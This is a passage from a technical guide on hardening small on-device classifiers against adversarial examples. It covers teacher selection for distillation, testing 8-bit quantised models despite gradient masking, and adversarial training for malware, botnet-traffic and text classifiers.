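| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points | 15% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points | 98% |

Of the four teachers, the least robust produced the most robust student. The most robust teacher's student scored below the 46.5% that a ResNet-18 reached when trained with TRADES and no teacher. The smallest teacher gave the worst result, so the older explanation that a large teacher's knowledge doesn't fit in a small student can't be the whole reason.

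Lee and Chung attribute this to overconfidence in some robust teachers. If an attack that fools the student barely affects the teacher, the teacher still gives the correct class a probability close to 100%. In the cat example, a teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 99% leaves a gap of 0.69, almost the same as the plain label. The student then gets none of the benefit of softer targets, and robust overfitting returns. To test this, they took a teacher that worked well and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its outputs. The student's overfitting rose with the teacher's confidence, although nothing else about the teacher had changed.

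Their 2026 paper extends its proof for a simplified two-layer network to distillation. The student's robust error on new data stays near one half if the teacher is confident on examples that the student can't learn robustly, but approaches zero if the teacher is uncertain about them.

The paper also uses this to choose a teacher. The maker trains one reference network with PGD, stops at its best epoch and collects the training pictures it misclassifies under attack. Each candidate teacher then classifies attacked versions of these pictures, and the maker measures the average entropy of its predictions. Entropy is zero for complete certainty and about 2.3 for an even spread over ten classes. In Lee and Chung's comparison of two teachers, the poor one had an entropy of 0.06 and the good one 1.88. Over a wider set of public models, teachers with higher entropy tended to have more robust students,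 while more robust teachers tended to have less robust ones. The candidates still have to be robust models, because an untrained network also has high entropy.

Lee and Chung's 2025 paper offers another remedy, SAAD, which gives more weight to pictures the teacher is uncertain about. With the strongest teacher, SAAD raised AutoAttack accuracy to 50.3% for ResNet-18 and 49.9% for MobileNet-V2, compared with 46.5% for both under TRADES. A well-suited teacher makes SAAD's correction largely unnecessary, since with one SAAD scored 52.7% on ResNet-18 and the existing IGDM method scored 52.6%. The choice of method still matters, as the five other methods tested with that teacher scored between 48.7% and 52.4%.

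### From phone-sized students to microcontrollers

The small students in these studies are still much larger than the MLPerf Tiny models. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, and MobileNet-V2 has about 2.3 million in its usual ten-class form. At 8 bits per weight, MobileNet-V2 takes up 2.3 MB, about 24 times as much as the 96 KB MLPerf Tiny image classifier and 7 times as much as the 325 KB person detector. It has about 60 times as many weights as the keyword spotter, which has 38,600. The distillation results apply fairly directly to phones, but the studies did not test students with fewer than 100,000 weights.

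Two findings probably carry over to very small students. An overconfident teacher is likely to do at least as much harm, because a very small student should have even more training pictures that it can't learn robustly. Soft targets should also remain useful, because they reduce the pressure to fit those pictures. The size of the gain is much less certain. A tiny network may be unable to use the extra information in the teacher's answers, or it may collapse to a constant answer before the teacher can help.

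Ye and colleagues' narrow ResNets are the closest in size to a 96 KB model, which holds at most about 96,000 8-bit weights and so falls between their two smallest networks. After pruning, those two had clean accuracies of 65% and 73% and robust accuracies of 38% and 43%. Allowing a few points for the difference between PGD and AutoAttack, a maker might expect 35% to 40% robust accuracy from a CIFAR-10 classifier of this size at 8/255. This rough estimate is based on 2019 training methods and doesn't include any loss from conversion to 8 bits. Newer methods may do better, and a task with two classes or a smaller perturbation budget should be easier. These image results don't give a usable estimate for the keyword spotter, which takes a different kind of input.

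### An order of attempts for a fixed parameter limit

The steps below start with the simplest options. At each step, the maker trains every candidate several times and compares them on held-out data under AutoAttack, because many of the differences above are smaller than the variation between training runs.

1. **Train the target network directly.** Use multi-step PGD with weight averaging, several random starts and at least two ways of setting the initial weights. Discard any run that gives nearly every input the same label. If all of them collapse, add batch normalisation or start from an ordinarily trained model, as in adversarial fine-tuning.
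2. **Prune from double the width.** Train the wider network adversarially, remove whole filters until it meets the limit, and train it adversarially again. If the double-width network also collapses, or if there is time for a second attempt, try four times the width. ADMM is worth the effort mainly when the starting network is much larger than the target.
3. **Redistribute the weights.** Try a narrower last stage with wider early ones, and let the pruning remove different proportions from different layers. Check working memory and running time on the actual chip.
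4. **Add a teacher.** Measure the entropy of several robust candidates on the pictures that the best network so far gets wrong under attack, and distil from one that is uncertain about them. Use a simple method such as RSLAD first, and keep the student only if it beats the best network from the earlier steps.
5. **Change the task or the limit.** If robust accuracy is still too low, merge classes that the device doesn't need to tell apart, or check whether the threat model really requires such a large budget. Otherwise the device needs room for more weights. In the 2019 tests, going from 45,000 weights to 180,000 raised robust accuracy by 8 points with training from scratch and by 5 with pruning, more than pruning alone gained at either size.

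## Testing the 8-bit model that is shipped

Most of the robust networks described so far compute with 32-bit numbers, but a microcontroller runs a version converted to 8 bits. Conversion slightly changes a network's outputs and makes it harder to attack with standard tools, and a failed attack is easy to mistake for robustness. The maker therefore has to test the converted model itself, using attacks that work despite rounding.

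### What rounding does to a small change

The conversion program rounds the weights once, before release, but the chip rounds the activations (the values passed from one layer to the next) every time the model runs. According to *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025), the scale is usually the range of values divided by 2^*b* − 1, where *b* is the number of bits. If a layer's activations run from 0 to 25.5, the scale at 8 bits is 25.5/255 = 0.1. With a zero point of 0, the chip stores an activation of 0.32 as 3, which reads back as 0.3.

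If an attack raises this activation by 0.02, to 0.34, the chip still stores 3 and the change is lost. If a second activation rises by the same amount, from 0.34 to 0.36, the chip stores 4 instead of 3. Rounding then makes the change five times as large, because the value that reaches the next layer rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

Rounding removes some small changes and enlarges others, but on average the two effects cancel out. If activations are spread evenly within steps of 0.1, raising them all by 0.02 moves one in five up a full step and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average change is still 0.02. An attack that pushes thousands of values in harmful directions can therefore keep most of its total effect. An attack that makes the smallest change needed to fool the 32-bit model is much more likely to fail after rounding, because it has no margin.

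The width of the steps depends on calibration, in which the maker runs sample data through the network to choose each layer's range. The simplest method uses the lowest and highest values, so a single outlier widens every step. If the range above had been 0 to 6, the scale would have been about 0.024, and a rise of 0.02 would have crossed a step about 85% of the time. The chip also sets any value outside the range to the nearest end of the range, which removes any change made beyond that end. Two conversions of the same trained network can therefore give different answers to the same attacked picture.

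### How the steps hide the gradient

A plot of the rounded value against the original value looks like a staircase, with a slope of zero on the flat parts and no defined slope at the jumps. A program computes a gradient by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between input and output, so a zero slope at the rounding step makes the gradient through that step zero. PGD then has no direction to follow.

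Estimating the gradient from queries has a similar problem, because a small shift doesn't give the attacker a useful estimate. Suppose the slope would be 1 without rounding, and the attacker shifts the activation in the example by 0.001. In 99 cases out of 100, the rounded value stays the same and the estimated slope is 0. In the remaining case, the rounded value jumps by 0.1 and the estimated slope is 100.

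Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, traced severe gradient masking in quantised networks to the rounding of activations. Rounding only the weights should cause much less masking, because the network then has slightly different weights but still responds smoothly to its input. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and measuring how much of it a network has.

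There are two common ways around the problem. One is the straight-through estimator, which rounds values when computing the output but treats the rounding as having a slope of 1 when computing the gradient. The other is to compute the attack on a smooth model and transfer it to the 8-bit model.

A transferred attack can also reveal masking. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) examined a 2-bit ResNet-18 that was PGD-trained on CIFAR-10. With the tanh activation function, the model's accuracy was 71.0% under a direct attack but 61.6% under a transferred one. A direct attack uses more information and should lower accuracy more, so the 71.0% was probably too high. With a different activation function, accuracy was 48.9% under the direct attack and 59.4% under the transferred one, which is the expected order.

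### Undefended models at three precisions

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested ten attacks and six defences on models small enough for microcontrollers, comparing 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of each model. Four of the defences change the training, and two clean the input. Two of the three tasks, CIFAR-10 and the person-detection data set Visual Wake Words, came from MLPerf Tiny. The third was to recognise four diseases in pictures of coffee plants.

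Conversion hardly affected clean accuracy, which fell from 88.3% at 32 bits to 87.5% at 8 bits for the CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy under attack depended heavily on where the researchers computed the attack, as the table shows for the undefended CIFAR-10 model.

| Query attack | 32-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, attack transferred from the 32-bit version |
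|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, L2 | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

ZOO estimates gradients from small differences in the model's scores. Run directly on the 8-bit model, it finished without changing a single pixel on average. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that increase the error. Both attacks did far more harm when transferred from another model, so the 8-bit model was vulnerable, but the direct attacks couldn't find the harmful inputs. Costa and Pinto also estimated the models' gradients numerically and found that 70% of the entries were zero at 32 bits and 88% at 8 bits.

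The Boundary and GeoDA attacks use only the predicted label and work from points on the decision boundary, so flat steps in the scores affect them less. They fooled the 8-bit model directly but needed larger changes than on the 32-bit model. The average L2 change rose from 0.19 to 1.38 for Boundary and from 0.77 to 2.08 for GeoDA.

Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision moves inputs farther from the decision boundary and so makes 8-bit models generally more robust. The evidence for this is weak. Quantization turns the model's output into a step function, which an attack searches less efficiently, so it may find a larger perturbation even if a smaller one would work.

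They also cite DeepFool, an attack that minimises the L2 change. Its examples left the 32-bit model with 6.6% accuracy and the 8-bit model with 78.4%. But the average L2 change was 0.08, which is typically 0.37 of a brightness level for each of the 3,072 colour values, and rounding the picture to whole levels removes most of it. AutoAttack's average change was about twice as large, and it left the 8-bit model with 9.8% accuracy, close to the 32-bit model's 7.1%. Most of the 8-bit model's apparent robustness had disappeared at a budget of about 1/255.

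### Adversarial training before conversion

For the training defences, Costa and Pinto trained the 32-bit model and then converted it. PGD adversarial training used a budget of 0.008, or about 2/255. Ensemble adversarial training used the same budget, with attacks computed on other networks.

The next table shows accuracy at 32 bits and then at 8 bits. The researchers computed both attacks, AutoAttack and the L∞ form of Carlini-Wagner, on the 32-bit version of the same model and transferred them to the 8-bit version. AutoAttack had a budget of about 1/255, or 2.3/255 for coffee, and Carlini-Wagner had no fixed budget.

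| Task and attack | No defence | Ensemble adversarial training | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 88.3% / 87.5% | 85.8% / 85.6% | 82.2% / 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 7.1% / 9.8% | 5.3% / 8.2% | 69.3% / 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% / 5.6% | 0.0% / 4.0% | 2.0% / 18.0% |
| Visual Wake Words, clean | 91.3% / 91.0% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 78.7% / 78.5% |
| Visual Wake Words, AutoAttack | 1.3% / 2.2% | 0.0% / 2.3% | 78.9% / 81.4% |
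| Visual Wake Words, Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% / 3.3% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 25.4% / 42.6% |
| Coffee, clean | 97.0% / 97.0% | 97.4% / 97.4% | 95.9% / 96.0% |
| Coffee, AutoAttack | 6.0% / 9.5% | 6.2% / 10.4% | 70.1% / 76.9% |
| Coffee, Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% / 3.3% | 0.0% / 7.0% | 12.5% / 29.5% |

PGD training gave large gains under AutoAttack, and the gains remained after conversion to 8 bits on all three tasks. However, the attacks made only small changes to the inputs, so the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's 73.2% is not evidence that a model of this size can exceed the 35% to 40% estimated earlier for 8/255. PGD training also greatly reduced clean accuracy on person detection, by more than 12 points.

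The Carlini-Wagner results look much worse partly because the attack changed the images more when the model was defended. On CIFAR-10, its average L∞ change was about 0.01 without a defence and 0.02 (about 5/255) with PGD training, which is more than twice the budget used in training. PGD training made the attacker change the images more, but gave little protection against these larger changes.

This attack keeps its changes small, and some examples that only just fool the 32-bit model are classified correctly again after rounding. An attack computed for the 8-bit model could correct for that, so the rise from 2.0% to 18.0% after conversion doesn't mean that rounding added 16 points of robustness. The same caution applies to the rise from 25.4% to 42.6% on Visual Wake Words.

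Ensemble adversarial training did about as badly as no defence. Costa and Pinto suggest that stronger attacks during training would have helped. They may be right, but this defence has the same basic weakness as retraining on stored examples, because the attacks used in training target another model's weights.

#### Distance to the decision boundary

An input's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. PGD training increased this distance, as estimated by DeepFool's average L2 change, from 0.08 to 0.42 on CIFAR-10, from 0.22 to 2.80 on Visual Wake Words and from 0.80 to 1.73 on coffee. Sinkhorn adversarial training, a variant of PGD training, had a similar effect.

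Costa and Pinto conclude that the increase remains after rounding. The DeepFool figures can't establish this alone because they come from the 32-bit models. The direct GeoDA attack on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model is better evidence. It reduced accuracy to 13% both with and without the defence, but the average L2 change rose from 2.08 to 5.12 with the defence. On the 8-bit coffee model, the change the Boundary attack needed nearly doubled, from 25.6 to 49.4. These attacks probably overestimate the true distances, but each needed much larger changes after PGD training.

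A maker who tested the 8-bit model only with the direct L∞ Square attack would have missed this benefit and concluded that adversarial training made the model slightly worse. Under that attack, PGD training raised the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 6.1% to 66.0% but lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy from 82.3% to 79.0%.

#### Two problems with the comparison

Some scores under attack are higher than the same model's clean accuracy. The 8-bit person detector with PGD training scored 78.5% on clean pictures and 88.0% under the direct L∞ Square attack. The researchers probably used a different, smaller sample for the attack. The direct-attack scores for this defence are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 pictures. With a sample of that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Small differences between direct attacks could therefore be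 sampling error, but the differences under AutoAttack are too large for that.

The comparison with input-cleaning defences is also unequal. Costa and Pinto tested feature squeezing on stored examples they had computed against the undefended model, without attacking the filter and model together. Feature squeezing scored 71.4% on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model under Carlini-Wagner, compared with 18.0% for PGD training, but this doesn't show that it is the stronger defence.

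### Attacking a copy of the 8-bit model

In a 2026 study of TinyML attacks, Huckelberry and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around masking without seeing the weights or scores. They used the 8-bit model's own labels to train an unquantised copy, computed attacks on the copy and transferred them to the original. The copies of the CIFAR-10 model agreed with it on only about five pictures in six, but the attacks still worked. PGD at 8/255 cut the undefended model's accuracy by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM cut it by 35.3 points.

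Huckelberry and colleagues compare the 47.3-point loss with a 19.7-point loss from the best earlier query attack that uses the model's scores. The 19.7 figure comes from Costa and Pinto's L2 Square attack, which changed individual values by as much as 0.22, or 56/255. The L∞ version, with a budget of about 4/255, caused a loss of only 5.2 points. These comparisons mix different budgets, norms and training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

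Label-only attacks did even more harm in the earlier study, where Boundary cut the 8-bit model's accuracy by 81.0 points and GeoDA cut it by 74.5. These attacks changed pictures by an average L∞ distance of 0.08 (about 20/255) and needed many queries for each one. An attacker who works on a copy of the model needs only one set of queries and can then produce any number of adversarial examples without the device.

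The most useful comparison is with the 32-bit version of the same model, which faced the same method and fell from 84.8% to 40.2%, a loss of 44.6 points. Quantisation therefore gave no protection here. The small difference between the two versions also does not support the study's claim that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised hardware. A simpler explanation is that both versions have much the same vulnerability, and that masking makes some query attacks fail on one of them.

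The copied-model attack was much weaker on person detection. The 8-bit model lost 10.4 points of accuracy under PGD and 12.7 under FGSM, while the 32-bit model lost 12.1 and 11.0. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a model with two classes has a simpler boundary that is harder to cross. The copies were also only about 70% to 72% accurate, so a better copy might do more harm. In Costa and Pinto's tests, AutoAttack computed on the actual 32-bit person detector reduced its undefended 8-bit version to 2.2% accuracy with about an eighth of the budget.

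These results weaken any claim that 8-bit models are naturally robust. Such a claim needs evidence that quantisation didn't hamper the attack itself, and a failed query attack doesn't provide it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of AI security on edge devices, claims instead that transferred attacks often work better on quantised models than on full-precision ones. The 2.7-point difference on CIFAR-10 is hardly enough to support that, and Costa and Pinto mostly found the reverse.

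Huckelberry and colleagues showed that an attacker can get past masking. They did not test adversarially trained models, so their results do not show how far PGD training would reduce the damage.

### A check on brain signals

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran a similar comparison on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Their classifiers identified which of four movements a person was imagining. Using 22-channel recordings from nine people, they trained every model with three random seeds. They attacked the 8-bit models through simulations that round values as the device would but still allow gradient calculations.

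The table shows accuracy for two compact networks under PGD at a budget of 0.005. The attack changed the signals after the system had standardised them, so this budget isn't comparable with one measured in pixel brightness.

| Network | Precision | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 57.7% | 42.4% |
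| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit | 57.6% | 42.1% |

When attacks had usable gradients, the 8-bit versions were as easy to fool as the 32-bit ones. Training EEGNet with simulated rounding also made no difference, and the model scored 22.5% under attack.

Attacks also transferred almost perfectly between precisions. Rehman and Shafique divided the accuracy lost to a transferred attack by the accuracy lost to a direct one, so a ratio of 1 means both attacks do equal harm. For EEGNet, the ratio was 0.994 for attacks transferred from the 32-bit model to the 8-bit model and 0.997 in the other direction.

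The gradients of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. Costa and Pinto reported a similarity of 0.00 for CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, even between the 32-bit and 16-bit versions, and used it to explain poor transfer. That figure is hard to reconcile with how well AutoAttack transferred in their tests, and may result from how they converted the models back to 32 bits to calculate the gradients.

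Pruning had a larger effect on transfer than rounding did. When Rehman and Shafique removed half of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy under a direct attack barely changed, at 23.6%, but transfer between the full and pruned versions fell to 0.963 in one direction and 0.928 in the other. A maker who tests a pruned model with attacks computed on the unpruned version may therefore overestimate its robustness.

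The researchers then ran the 8-bit models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer far more powerful than a microcontroller. Predictions on the device matched those in the simulation 95% to 98% of the time, for both clean and attacked signals. Some layers of EEGNet still ran at 32 bits on the device, so this wasn't a test of a fully 8-bit model. The study didn't include adversarially trained models, but it does show that undefended 8-bit models are vulnerable to attacks on signals as well as images.

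### A test procedure

The steps below apply to any defence. The maker should also run all of them on an undefended model converted in the same way. If an attack can't fool that model, its failure against the defended one is very little evidence that the defence works.

1. Test the exact file that will ship, on the chip or in an emulator that gives identical outputs. Converting the model again with different calibration data or software can change the steps, so a new file needs a new test.
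2. Build a copy for computing gradients. It should use the same scales, zero points and limits as the shipped file, with a straight-through estimator for the rounding. Compare the two on clean and attacked inputs. If they agree much less often than the 95% to 98% in the EEG study, the copy is probably wrong.
3. Run adaptive attacks on the copy, using PGD with several random starts and AutoAttack. Round the results to values the device can receive, check that they are still within the budget, and score them on the shipped file. Add PGD steps until accuracy stops falling. In a pilot test by Rehman and Shafique, 10, 20 and 50 steps all gave 37.36%.
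4. Add transferred attacks from the 32-bit version and from a separately trained model. They should use the whole budget, because an attack that stops just past the other model's boundary may not survive rounding.
5. Run query attacks on the shipped file itself. Use one that needs only labels and, if the file gives scores, one that uses those. Their trial changes have to be large enough to cross rounding steps.
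6. Repeat the tests with growing budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and finish with 128/255. At that last budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than a constant answer. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is failing.
7. Use the same test inputs throughout, and report clean accuracy on them beside every robust score. Count an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and under every attack at that budget.
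8. Use enough inputs. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points with 200 inputs, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. If one class is rare, it needs enough examples of its own.

Several attacks are necessary even when gradients work well. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a large CIFAR-10 network scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD at 8/255 but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

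The counting rule in step 7 follows *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which calls the result sample-wise worst-case accuracy. This figure can be much lower than the accuracy under any single attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but fool completely different inputs, the model classifies only 20% of inputs correctly under both, and a real attacker who can try both would succeed on the other 80%.

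None of these tests covers sticker-like patches, which still fooled two large 8-bit image models about 60% to 65% of the time in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025).

### Results that should raise suspicion

Some results point to a faulty test, and the studies above contain several of them.

| Result | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A transferred attack does more harm than a direct one | The undefended 8-bit CIFAR-10 model scored 82.3% under a direct Square attack and 29.9% under a transferred one (Costa and Pinto) | Gradient masking or a weak direct attack |
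| The attack leaves accuracy exactly where it was | ZOO left the same model at 87.5% and changed no pixels (Costa and Pinto) | The trial changes disappeared in rounding |
| Two similar attacks disagree widely | The 8-bit CIFAR-10 model with PGD training scored 79.5% under Boundary and 13.0% under GeoDA (Costa and Pinto) | One attack failed, or the two made changes of very different sizes |
| Accuracy is higher under attack than without it | The 8-bit person detector with PGD training scored 88.0% under attack and 78.5% on clean pictures (Costa and Pinto) | Different or very small samples |
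| Accuracy barely falls, but it was low already | EEGNet with 70% of its weights removed went from 26.0% to 24.0% (Rehman and Shafique) | The model was close to guessing among four classes |

Two other signs need a series of tests. Accuracy that levels off well above chance as the budget grows suggests masking. If accuracy keeps falling each time the maker adds more PGD steps, the attack had not finished its search.

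An 8-bit model that scores far better than its 32-bit version also needs checking. The maker can continue the attack on the gradient copy, starting from the inputs that fooled only the 32-bit model. If a few more steps within the same budget fool the shipped model, the scores differed because the first attack was too weak.

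## Malware, network traffic and text classifiers

The perturbation budgets used so far suit pictures and sensor signals, whose numerical values an attacker can shift slightly. Phones may also run classifiers that check apps for malware or screen what people type into a chatbot, and routers may run ones that look for malicious traffic. Programs, traffic records and sentences change in discrete steps, and many changes stop the program from running, make the record describe impossible traffic or alter the sentence's meaning.

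### Changes that correspond to something real

A malware detector often describes an app by thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks to read text messages. An attacker can switch a feature from 0 to 1 but can't change it by a small amount such as 8/255. Some switches would also stop the malware from working. For example, an app needs to be able to read text messages to steal them. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes attacks that don't change the working parts of a program, including one that adds an unused section to the program file and changes only that section.

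Traffic records contain counts that depend on one another. Suppose a record lists 10 connections, 200 bytes per connection and 2,000 bytes in total. If an attack changes only the total, to 2,010, the record describes traffic that can't exist. A realistic attack would also have to raise the bytes per connection to 201.

An adversarial change to text has to preserve the meaning and shouldn't look suspicious. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared an attack that misspells words with one that replaces them with synonyms. An automatic proofreader filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks.

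A feature-level attack changes the numbers the classifier receives without checking that any real input could produce them. A realistic attack produces an input that could exist and still serves the attacker's purpose, either by editing the program or sentence itself or by editing the numbers while enforcing the rules that link them.

### The inner step becomes a search

In adversarial training on images, PGD follows the gradient to a harmful change. For a program *z*, the maker instead wants the permitted sequence of edits *T* that raises the loss most:

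max_T ℓ(θ, φ(*T*(*z*)))

Here φ is the step that turns a program into features. It usually has no gradient, and the maker generally can't work backwards from a harmful set of features to a program that has them. The attack therefore has to use trial and error. It edits the program, extracts the features again, and keeps the edit if the classifier's score moves in the right direction.

Generating adversarial malware by editing real program files takes far longer than using PGD. In tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.002 seconds per Windows malware sample, while AIMED, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and select edits, took 45 seconds. At those rates, attacking 10,000 programs once would take about 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with AIMED.

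Few makers have the resources to run such a search for every batch. Instead, they can attack only some of the programs, attack once per epoch, or reuse attacked programs for a while. Each of these brings adversarial training closer to iterated retraining such as RAD, which also attacks each new version of the model. The two methods then differ in how many weight updates pass between attacks and whether the maker keeps the old examples.

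*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) notes that earlier malware studies had only retrained their detectors. It applied the min-max objective to adversarially modified malware that still worked. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences. Of the defences borrowed from image classification, only adversarial training was effective.

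### When unrealistic attacks are enough

Because feature-level attacks are much faster, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on them also protects against realistic attacks. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, on misspelled or synonym-swapped sentences. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), they trained a small neural network on examples from PGD or from FENCE, an attack whose examples satisfy the rules linking the features. None of the PGD examples satisfied those rules.

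The table shows robust accuracy under a realistic attack. PWWS is a second synonym attack, which none of the models had trained on.

| Data set | Attack in the test | No defence | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
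| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples was sufficient for botnet detectors. For text classifiers, it gave between a third and just over half of the gain from realistic training, and using four times as many misspelled sentences did not close the gap. For Windows malware detectors, the same approach gave little or no protection against the AIMED attack.

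Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction and size of the changes. In the malware tests, the unrealistic changes pointed in different directions from the realistic ones and were much smaller. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because the average cosine similarity between unrealistic and realistic changes was about as high for text (0.89 to 0.92) as for botnets (0.88 to 0.97), yet the results were very different.

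It may matter more whether the unrealistic attack's permitted changes include the realistic ones. In the botnet tests, PGD and FENCE had the same L2 budget, so PGD could in principle reach every record that FENCE could. A model that resists every change within that budget also resists the realistic ones. Misspellings don't include synonyms, so a model can learn to resist misspellings and remain vulnerable to synonyms.

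The perfect botnet scores also need to be checked against the false-alarm rate, because the researchers attacked only botnet records and a model that labelled all traffic as botnet would score 100%. They measured ordinary performance by the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well the model ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic. That area hardly changed after PGD training, but it doesn't depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. A device maker would still need the false-alarm rate at the threshold the device will use.

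### Android malware: features and model design

Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 1,000 trained models and 3,000 evaluations over six months. They combined:

- two collections of Android apps, DREBIN20 and APIGraph;
- two ways of describing an app, both with yes-or-no features: DREBIN, which has very many features that are mostly 0, and RAMDA, which has far fewer and is denser;
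- three classifiers: a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a neural network;
- two feature-level attacks (PGD and JSMA) and two realistic ones (PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid).

The L0 limit on changed features ranged from 5 to 100. PK-Greedy has full knowledge of the classifier, while EvadeDroid has none and relies on queries. For realistic training, the researchers precomputed which features each program edit would change. This cut the time per example from more than 200 seconds to about one second, but an epoch of training the neural network against PK-Greedy could still take around 15 hours.

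Training on realistic attack examples did not always protect better than training on unrealistic ones. On DREBIN features, a neural network trained on PK-Greedy examples gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA's unrealistic examples gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. This is probably because each realistic attack uses its own set of program edits, and training on PK-Greedy's edits did little to prepare the network for EvadeDroid's. JSMA could change any feature, so its examples covered more of both sets.

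Unrealistic training could hurt ordinary performance, depending on the classifier. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps from DREBIN20. F1 combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The budget is the same within each row but differs between rows.

| Classifier and features | No defence | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
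| Linear, DREBIN | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Linear, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

The neural network lost almost nothing under any attack, while the linear model lost up to 20 points with unrealistic training and at most one with PK-Greedy. A flexible model can resist many impossible changes with little other loss, but a linear model has to move its whole boundary, which causes errors on real apps. This matters for the smallest devices, which may only have room for a linear model or a single tree.

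Training on realistic attacks preserved the simple models' accuracy but often gave them little robustness. The linear model trained on EvadeDroid examples gained only 0.5% in robustness against PK-Greedy with DREBIN features, but 31.7% with RAMDA features. Bostani and colleagues attribute such differences to the number of features. Fewer features allow fewer combinations, so the attacks used in training can cover more of the model's weak points. A maker who chooses the features can therefore improve the defence by using fewer of them. This also saves memory, but in these experiments it lowered clean F1 for every undefended model.

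The study's results also contradict the idea that training needs the attack that raises the loss most. PGD usually finds examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence, while JSMA finds less extreme ones. Half of the 240 models trained on JSMA examples were more robust than their PGD counterparts, which suggests that neither attack is better as a general rule. The proportion of attacked samples is also worth tuning, because increasing it usually helped the neural network with little downside but made the linear model much less accurate on ordinary apps.

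#### Four mistakes in evaluation

Bostani and colleagues name four assumptions that can make a malware test misleading.

A hardened model may score well because the undefended version already resisted the attack. Relative gain accounts for this by dividing the increase in robust accuracy by the room for improvement. If *R*ᵥ is the undefended model's robust accuracy and *R*ₕ the hardened model's, the relative gain is 100 × (*R*ₕ − *R*ᵥ)/(100 − *R*ᵥ). A rise from 40% to 70% is a relative gain of 50%. This measure is useful for comparing training methods, but robust accuracy is enough for choosing which model to ship. A model that goes from 80% to 85% has a relative gain of only 25%, yet it is safer than the one at 70%.

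EvadeDroid, which used no knowledge of the model, often did more harm than PK-Greedy, which used full knowledge, because EvadeDroid could make different edits to the program. A test therefore needs both kinds of attack.

**Repeated runs make the result reliable.** For large studies, Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds instead of repeating each run. This makes a result reproducible but doesn't show how much of it is due to chance. For a decision tree trained with PGD on RAMDA features, robust accuracy was 58.1% at a budget of 50 changes, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. Chance in a single run could easily explain this drop and recovery. A maker hardening a single small model should train it with several seeds, since the extra compute is manageable.

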